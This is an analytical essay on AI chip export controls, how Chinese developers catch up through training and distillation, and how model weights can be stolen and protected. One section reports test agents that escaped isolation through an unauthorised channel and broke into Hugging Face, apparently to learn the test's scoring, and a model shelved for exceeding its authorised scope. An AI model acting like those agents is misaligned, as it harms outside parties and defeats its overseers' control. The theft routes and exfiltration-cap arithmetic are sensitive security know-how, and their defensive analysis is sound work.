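The main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an export license to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide applications case by case.

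The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, calls this threshold notably low. It also describes BIS's measures against evasion. An operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among data centres that function as one system. If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. The duty also falls on whoever has the chips later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting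 GPU Remote Access* (2026), another firm's guide, explains that an operator needs a license to start serving Chinese customers above the threshold with chips that arrived for a permitted use. Operators who were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one.

A second provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers chips likely to be diverted. It exempts companies based in the United States if their suppliers report shipments every month.

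The same rule tightened control of chips, at least on paper, and formally removed the Biden administration's export control on the weights of certain AI models. No one had ever enforced the control on weights.

### What the rental rule could achieve

ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's computing power, and about a third of what Chinese companies could use to train the most advanced models. That third equals about 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and in April it had put the rented share of all Chinese computing power at more than a third. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, offers some support. It suggests that six leading models from four Chinese companies show signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those companies could get only by renting or smuggling.

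ChinaTalk expects that, at the end of 2028, every ten percentage points of rented computing the rule actually stops would put China a little over a month further behind in frontier computing. At that rate, the six-month delay in its title would require stopping somewhat more than half of the rented computing. If a six-month delay in computing became a six-month delay in capability, and task lengths doubled every four months, the delay would multiply the American lead in task length by about 2.8. But ChinaTalk expects the capability gap to be narrower than the computing gap, because followers learn from leaders, distil their models and might steal their weights.

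Several things could make the rule weaker than it looks:

- It exempts computing used only for systems that rank or recommend products and content. DayOne, which runs the two largest of the sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. BIS would have to check what that customer is really computing.
- It applies to data centres abroad, so for now a Chinese company could rent the same chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.
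- Chips already reach Chinese users through intermediaries. The US government has confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.
- BIS may lack the power to do all this. As WilmerHale points out, the bureau had supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, and Congress has not passed it.

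Politics may matter more than any of these. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licenses to sell certain chips to China. By 11 May the Bureau had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the main model concerned. The government was therefore willing to let China buy many chips in the same year that it moved to stop China renting them. The signals since have been just as mixed. On 23 November, Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. That same day Nvidia's board, under pressure from President Trump, reinstated the chief executive who had resigned in a scandal linked to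 Megaspeed. ChinaTalk thinks enforcement is now in doubt. But Lau and colleagues report bipartisan support for putting stricter chip controls into the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

Even if the rule worked perfectly, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would keep the other two-thirds of their frontier computing, the equivalent of about 2.4 million H100s. That is plenty to run a stolen model on a huge scale, though it would leave less for training the next one. A foreign data centre could also keep renting up to 760 H100s to Chinese customers without a license, enough for about 46,000 agents by the upper bound above. That fixed threshold will allow more work as software improves. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year.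 At that rate, after a year, 760 chips will do work that takes about 2,300 now.

Chip controls therefore work best against dangers that need many chips, such as a rival state training frontier models or building an enormous AI workforce, and even there they only cause a delay of months. They do almost nothing to stop a small group that has one dangerous model and one machine. Guarding the weights is a better defence against such a group, at least while the model is closed. Chip controls also give Chinese companies more reason to steal a good model if they can no longer rent enough chips to train one, and ChinaTalk concludes that the rule makes security at American companies more important.

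### When the model does not obey

So far this section has assumed that the copies are loyal workers. A holder with 600,000 agents it cannot rely on has much less power than one with 600,000 reliable agents, and the unreliable agents may endanger the holder as well as everyone else.

The clearest evidence comes from a July 2026 test in which OpenAI measured its models' hacking abilities using about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR studied the records and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 of them had taken part in breaking into Hugging Face. METR concluded that the main aim of the attack seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

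OpenAI had the weights, chips and logs throughout, and no outsider had taken any of them, but the company took days to realise what its own agents had done. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

The agents were taking a hacking test, so it is unsurprising that they hacked something, and better isolation might have kept them inside the test. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they were trying to escape from OpenAI for good or to gain power over it. Once OpenAI knew, it could contain them, and it later paused some of its training for two weeks. Control of the weights and servers gave the company considerable power, since it could stop its agents and train their successors differently.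 But that control did not ensure that the agents stayed within their task, or that anyone noticed when they left it.

A second case shows the commercial cost. At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had what may have been one of the best sets of weights in the world, but decided it could not sell access to them. A less careful holder might have gone ahead, so the case is evidence of OpenAI's caution as well as the model's unreliability. OpenAI could still study the model and perhaps use it internally under close supervision.

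An unreliable model is a bigger problem when more copies of it are running. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 goes beyond its instructions on a given day. A company with 100 agents would see its first case after about three months, on average. With 600,000 agents there would be 60 cases a day, and the staff would have to find them in more text than any group of people could read. The holder could use other AI models as monitors, but copies of the same model may share its faults. In the Hugging Face case, more than half of the agents joined in, which is much worse than scattered errors.

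A state seeking military advantage is seriously limited if it can't rely on its model to obey. A cyber command would want its agents to attack one network and leave neighbouring ones alone, because accidentally attacking a hospital or another country could start a conflict its leaders did not choose. Until it trusts the agents to do this, it will probably keep a person in charge of each important step, which limits the operation to human speed. A government that expects to lose a race may accept the risk anyway, which would make the weights more dangerous without giving the government much more control.

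A thief faces all of these problems with fewer ways to deal with them. The developer knows how it trained the model, has records of earlier failures and employs people who work on them. The thief can easily remove the model's refusals, but the model can still misunderstand instructions, exceed them or cheat on tasks. The thief would also struggle to tell whether someone had trained the model to secretly serve someone else, a possibility that matters most when governments take charge of weights.

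## How rivals catch up without taking the weights

Even perfect security would not keep a model's abilities exclusive for long, because a rival can train an equally good model of its own. It can do this independently or through distillation, which means training on the answers of the model it wants to match. Most rivals probably do some of both. The time this takes limits how much a rival gains by stealing the weights. If it can build an equivalent in six months, the theft saves it roughly six months.

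### Training an equivalent model

A rival working independently goes through the same stages as the leader. It gathers trillions of tokens of text and code and chooses a network design, usually after many small trial runs. It then trains the model to predict the next token (pretraining) and refines it for particular tasks with worked examples and reinforcement learning (post-training).

A rival that goes second knows that the goal is reachable and can skip some of the leader's failed experiments. It can also read published research, take apart open-weight models, hire people from the leading companies and test the leader's product to see what it does well.

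It still needs chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴, about 11 times fewer, to train Kimi K2.5. At 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per H100, the speed assumed in the previous section, the smaller run takes

(5.8 × 10²⁴) / (3 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 224,000 chip-days

or about 2,240 chips for 100 days. The 760 H100s that a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese customers without a license could do it in just under ten months. This counts only the run that produced the model. The experiments that come before it can easily use more.

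Despite the difference in computing, the two models score similarly on Epoch's capabilities index, at 150.0 for GPT-5 and 148.2 for Kimi K2.5, and their margins of error overlap. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5.

### The catch-up formula

A follower can match a model with fewer chips if it waits for training methods to improve. Suppose the leader trains a model with an amount of computation C, and the amount needed for that same capability falls by a factor of a each year. After t years it is C / aᵗ. A follower with C / k to spend can match the model once

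C / aᵗ = C / k, which gives t = ln k / ln a

The result depends heavily on a, and published estimates of a differ widely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is slightly less than a factor of 3 a year, for pretraining alone. Ho's later estimate for the whole process, mentioned earlier, is 10. Aaron Scher got 16 to 60 in a forum post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less computation than any earlier model, and he warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

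For a follower with a tenth of the leader's computation, these rates give the following delays:

| Yearly fall in computation needed (a) | Basis | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 25 months |
| 6 | Illustrative value between Ho's two estimates | 15 months |
| 10 | Ho, the whole process | 12 months |
| 16 | Scher, low end | 10 months |
| 60 | Scher, high end | 7 months |

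Kimi K2.5 arrived sooner than the formula predicts at any of these rates. With k at about 11, the formula gives a delay of 27 months at a = 3 and 7 months at a = 60, but Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months. Fitting that delay would take an a of about 170, which is hard to believe as a rate of improvement in methods. However, one pair of models is weak evidence, and the result depends heavily on Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5's computation. If OpenAI used half as much, the a that fits drops to about 40.

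The formula also assumes that the leader's training run was efficient for its time, that the follower has equally good data and staff, and that the follower learns of better methods as soon as anyone does. If the leader keeps its best methods secret, the follower needs extra time to rediscover them. But the formula also holds the follower's computation fixed, while most serious followers keep buying or renting more. If that supply grows by a factor of g each year, the delay falls to ln k / (ln a + ln g). With a and g both at 3, a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's computation needs about 13 months instead of 25.

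Because k appears inside a logarithm, halving a follower's chips adds only about eight months of delay at a = 3 and under four at a = 10, however far behind the follower already was. This helps explain why chip controls delay followers by only months.

Scher's high estimates may also partly reflect distillation. If the efficient models in his sample learned partly from other models' answers, their developers needed less computation because someone else had already trained those other models. In that case, a = 60 does not describe what a follower could do alone.

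### How far behind the followers are

Evaluators measure capability lag by finding the earliest date when a leading model matched a follower's score. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. Its previous figures, from October 2025, were three months and about 7 points.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a wider gap. That spring, it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, from the Beijing company also known as Zhipu, level with the six-month-old GPT-5.2. On cyber tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), looking at cyber tasks alone, estimated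 a lag of four to seven months in July. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the same method to the Artificial Analysis index and found that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind.

Most later measurements are at the longer end. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in a September test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. It also lists a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks in October, when Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

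| Evaluator and date | Follower | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, on average | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some unpublished tests | 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several fields | 6 months |
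| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Visual and spatial reasoning | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the lag for GLM-5.2 alone are 3.4, 4 and 6 months, so the choice of tests must explain much of the disagreement. For example, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, but on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. The figures DeepSeek chose to publish imply a lag of only about two months.

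Public tests can make a follower seem closer to the leader than it is. Their questions leak into training data, developers tune their models to do well on them, and two models that both score near 100% may still differ a lot on harder problems. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside hosts, which may run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running the downloaded weights itself and checking that it could reproduce a score the developer had reported.

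The way evaluators combine tests matters too. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale CAISI uses to report ability, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, the formula expects GPT-5.5 to succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI gives each of its five fields equal weight. An evaluator who gave more weight to mathematics, where the models are nearly tied, would find a shorter lag.

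CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in showing that American models are well ahead. But it committed to its tests before it saw the results, and Epoch's two figures from the autumn are not far from CAISI's. The typical lag behind released models seems to be four to eight months, with the longer figures more believable for tasks that developers can't easily train their models to do. These measurements all start from release dates, but leading companies use their models internally before release, so the lag behind the best existing model is longer.

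At the rate used earlier, with task lengths doubling every four months, a lag of four to eight months means the leader's model can manage tasks two to four times as long as its rivals' models can.

UK AISI and CAISI published scores for Kimi K3 but no lag in months, and the index gap given earlier for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, doesn't convert precisely into time. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which suggests that it could break into a small, poorly defended company if someone gave it a way in. The evaluators also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The best American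 models turned about 20 of these into attacks that could run any code, but Kimi K3 managed none.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, whose abilities the developer wants. The developer writes or generates a large set of problems, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It throws out bad answers, for instance by running code to see whether it works. Then it trains the student to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time, using the same loss as in ordinary training. The developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts, and use the grades for reinforcement learning.

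A developer that has the teacher's weights can do better. At each step the teacher assigns a probability q to every possible next token, and the student can learn to match all of them at once by minimising

L = −Σ q log p

where p is the student's probability for each token and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the teacher gives 60% to one word and 35% to another, the student learns that both are reasonable. A customer with hosted access usually gets only the word the teacher picked, and so learns less from each answer.

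The teacher's answers are most useful if they include its reasoning. A worked solution shows the student which steps to try and how to notice a mistake, while a correct final number teaches it very little about how to solve the next problem. Companies that sell closed models therefore often hide the full reasoning, and distillers try to extract it.

Training on another model's answers involves much less text than pretraining. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run. A dataset of that size can change how a model works through a coding task, but it can't replace the broad knowledge the model gets from pretraining.

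Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes the same distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects a crackdown on distillation to affect post-training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagship models. Limits on rented chips would mainly affect the large pretraining runs that flagship models need.

Distillation also transfers only what the developer thinks to ask about. The student can imitate the teacher well on problems like those in its training set and still fail on unusual ones, especially if it is a much smaller model. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that distillation can preserve selected skills in a cheaper system but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Washington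 Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused China of industrial-scale theft while acknowledging that the copies, which sell for less, lack the full capabilities of American models. He also said that the method lets developers deliberately strip out security measures. If a developer leaves the teacher's refusals out of the training set, the student is not trained to copy them.

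A student model can surpass its teacher. Once distillation has given it reasonable behaviour, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can improve it further, and it can learn different skills from different teachers. Distillation is therefore a shortcut to the stage where a company's own post-training starts to work well. Its value depends on how much of that training the company can afford.

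### The accusations

Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that by early 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had accused firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google described similar attempts on Gemini.

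On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory about six Chinese companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* sets out the allegations against each:

| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
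| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, for its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning and reinforcement learning data, and attempts to plant hidden instructions in Claude Code |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

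The agencies said that the companies had sent requests through resellers and cloud providers that remove identifying details, and had switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. They also disputed DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for its training cost, saying it left out the cost of the distilled data. They were more careful about Beijing's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

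None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions. Moonshot also declined to comment to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Before the advisory, Moonshot had told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation.

China's Commerce Ministry answered for them, calling the claims groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Chen and Li (2026) reported the response in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that does not answer the complaint, which is about fake accounts and broken terms of service.

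Later that month, according to VOA, Anthropic said it had disrupted further attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

### How much distillation explains

CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. If they are right, American companies could slow these rivals a great deal by guarding their models' answers. But evidence that a company collected millions of answers does not show how good its model would have been without them. A clean test would be to post-train the same base model twice, with and without the American answers, and compare the results, but the companies that could do this have little reason to publish what they find.

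Several researchers doubt that distillation explains the best Chinese models. When US officials accused Moonshot of IP theft over Kimi K3 in July, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some praised the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Those innovations don't rule out distillation, because a company can design a better architecture and still train it on another model's answers.

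Reuters's review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents is the best independent evidence that distillation is widespread. It found universities and companies using American models to answer questions and write code, software firms automating the process, and officials encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for factories. Most of these findings concern small models for industrial use, so they show that distillation is routine in China but are much weaker evidence of whether Moonshot could have built Kimi K3 without it.

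The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model did so badly on tests of exploit development. This is plausible because American providers block many requests for exploits, so a distiller would collect few good examples. However, having less computing power or putting less work into training for hacking might produce the same weakness.

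Chips seem to matter at least as much as distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and one source told Reuters that the new chip rules could delay it into 2027 or later. These claims come from people close to the companies, who may want to blame Washington for delays with other causes. But if distillation accounted for most of the companies' progress, losing rented chips should not double the time between models.

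So distillation has probably shortened post-training and helped followers most in areas such as coding, where they can collect and check many answers. Pretraining, which uses most of a follower's chips and gives a model its broad abilities, would continue without distillation. Some of the uncertainty may clear up in 2027. If American companies succeed in blocking distillation, followers should fall further behind in coding and reasoning, even if they keep their chips.

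### What it costs to make distillation harder

Distillation, unlike stealing the weights, happens through the developer's service, in requests that look much like ordinary work. Any defence against it therefore also affects some innocent customers.

Providers can ask customers for identity documents, refuse users from certain countries and look for groups of accounts that share payment details or send similar requests. These checks make large campaigns more expensive, but a distiller can still get access through what the agencies call transfer stations, grey-market resellers that hide where requests come from. If providers restrict resellers too, small companies that buy access to several models through one account lose a convenient service. The checks also reduce customers' privacy, and people without the right documents or address may lose access altogether.

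Hiding a model's reasoning keeps the most valuable training material from distillers, but they get around this by asking the model to narrate how it might have reached an answer it has already given. In October, Anthropic added a feature called "preserved thinking", which stops users from editing the record of a conversation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). The company also separated its models from one another more strictly, which matters because reasoning can leak between them. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the security firm Xint found such a flaw at OpenAI.

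This has drawbacks for honest users too. A programmer whose agent has deleted the wrong file would like to see why, and a safety researcher may need the full reasoning to tell whether a model is cheating. Developers also edit conversation records for ordinary reasons, such as removing a mistake before the model builds on it.

A provider can also withhold token probabilities or cap how much each customer may request. Caps inconvenience customers with large legitimate jobs, and a distiller with thousands of accounts can keep each one under the cap. The agencies also suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to find out.

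If a provider gives altered answers to suspected distillers, false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose it has 10 million customers, of whom 1,000 are distillers, and its detector catches 90% of distillers but also flags one honest customer in 1,000. It would flag 900 distillers and about 10,000 honest customers, so about 92% of the people getting altered answers would be honest. A company that relied on the model for medical or engineering work could be badly hurt, while a careful distiller would catch many altered answers by running the code or comparing several models. If the provider openly blocks accounts instead, wrongly flagged customers can at least complain, so blocking is the better choice unless the detector is extremely accurate.

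Finally, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to intellectual-property theft. That month, Commerce officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators, who said they were open to acting against real theft but promised nothing specific. By mid-October, according to Zhou, Washington had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation.

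It is unclear how much a listing would deter distillation. In May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plans would worry Chinese developers. A listing restricts exports to a company, but these companies already have trouble buying the best American chips, and export restrictions do not stop a reseller from passing on a model's answers. Sanctions could also hurt American businesses that simply use a cheap Chinese model, and China's Commerce Ministry has promised to retaliate. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, for other reasons. Seventeen months later, it published GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at the time.

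## How weights could be stolen and what protecting them takes

Stealing the weights saves a rival developer some months of catching up. For a criminal or terrorist group, which could never train a frontier model itself, theft may be the only way to get one until somebody publishes an equivalent. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission on China, gives two further motives. Anthropic had not put its Mythos model on general sale, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models have found. A hacker would want these lists as much as the model.

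### RAND's scale

Most discussion of the problem uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organisation RAND (2024) drew up after interviewing 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It lists 38 routes to a model's weights, in nine categories:

| Category | Routes | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses a software flaw to take control of a machine |
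| Compromising credentials | 4 | Gets hold of passwords or access rights that belong to staff |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeats the system that decides who may enter |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds a less protected copy or a badly configured system |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits machine learning software, or rebuilds a model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdrops, or picks up signals that leak from equipment |
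| Physical access | 7 | Reaches the building or the machines, by stealth or by force |
| Supply chain | 3 | Goes through a supplier's products, code or staff |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, pressures or plants an employee |

RAND counts distillation among the AI-specific attacks, although it doesn't require access to the weights file. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the routes RAND lists, mostly against targets other than AI companies. Strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. A perfectly maintained network is little help if an employee takes a bribe or someone leaves a spare copy of the weights on an ordinary server.

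RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, and defines each security level by the class that it should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, logs of sensitive actions, outside reviews |
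| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Central storage, access only through restrictive software, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted processing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely disconnected network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

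The layers help only if they are independent. If each one fails against one attack in ten, four independent layers would all fail against about one attack in 10,000. But if a single administrator can switch off all four, they give almost no protection against that administrator.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for the top level, describes the SL5 attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND claims only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most such operations. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed completely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable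 states.

### Limiting the data that can leave

One defence takes advantage of the size of the file. If a file has S bytes and the connection carries R bits a second, copying it out takes

T = 8S / R

At one byte per parameter, the weights of Mistral Large 4 take up roughly 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A developer can install hardware that caps how fast data leaves the systems holding the weights, which slows theft even if nobody notices it.

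| Outgoing data rate | Whole file | File compressed to half its size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 23 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 97 days | 49 days |

At one megabit a second, copying the weights takes more than three months. The developer has that long to notice, and the model will probably no longer be the leading one by the time the thief has all of it. Compression weakens this defence, because a four-bit copy performs slightly worse but takes only 49 days, about as long as the median leading model stays in first place. A thief willing to accept a worse model could compress it further.

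A thief also does not need every part of the file. A network with some parts missing can recover much of its ability through further training, at far less than the cost of the original training. A thief who already has an earlier version might need only the changes. A slow theft is still worthwhile for a group interested in biological weapons, because the model's age hardly matters for that purpose.

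The cap also restricts legitimate traffic. At about four bytes per token, an agent writing 50 tokens a second produces 1,600 bits a second, so one megabit a second carries the output of about 600 agents. The 10,000 chips could run at most 600,000 agents, which would need about one gigabit a second. A thief who hid stolen data in just 1% of that traffic could remove the whole file in about ten days. A tight cap therefore suits a model that a company uses for its own research much better than one it sells to millions of customers. This may partly explain what RAND calls a heated debate among its experts. Some thought such caps extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal work. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the method works only while the weights are much larger than the necessary output. They suggest making the output smaller, for instance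 by deleting the model's reasoning before sending out its answer.

A cap on outgoing data cannot protect the ideas behind a model. A training method that fits in a ten-kilobyte note crosses a one-megabit connection in less than a tenth of a second, and an engineer can memorize it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's scale to these secrets and count 44 routes by which they could get out, many of them through conversations and careless staff. They conclude that methods are much harder to contain than weights. A state with plenty of chips could steal the methods and train its own model, so guarding the weights protects less against such a state than against a small group that could not use the methods.

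### The other protections and their costs

Each copy of the weights is another target, and RAND considers reducing the number of copies an urgent measure. A company could complete most of the measures RAND considers urgent in about a year. However, a company that sells a model needs copies near its customers. Anthropic's arrangement with three cloud companies brings in business and keeps the service running if one of them fails, but it also gives attackers more buildings and employees to target.

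Limits on staff access are more contentious. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them was cut to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. A restrictive interface reduces the disagreement because it lets researchers run experiments on the model and see the results without being able to copy the weights.

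A developer can encrypt weights in storage or in transit, but the chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Encrypted processing, usually called confidential computing, keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the processor. Before it receives the key, the processor proves cryptographically what software it is running, so a hacker who controls the rest of the machine should see only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this as the next step, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on the machine's main processor for part of the protection, and makers of commercial chips did not claim that their products resist physical attack. Chip companies need years to add such features.

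The draft SL5 standard combines these measures with isolation. The developer's research network has no connection to the outside, and the weights are kept within it in even more isolated "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only code that has passed tests and carries a cryptographic signature can run in an enclave. Data too large for the outgoing cap must travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. Companies might have to stop training single models across distant sites, because such training constantly exchanges large amounts of data between them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance connection can be made safe enough.

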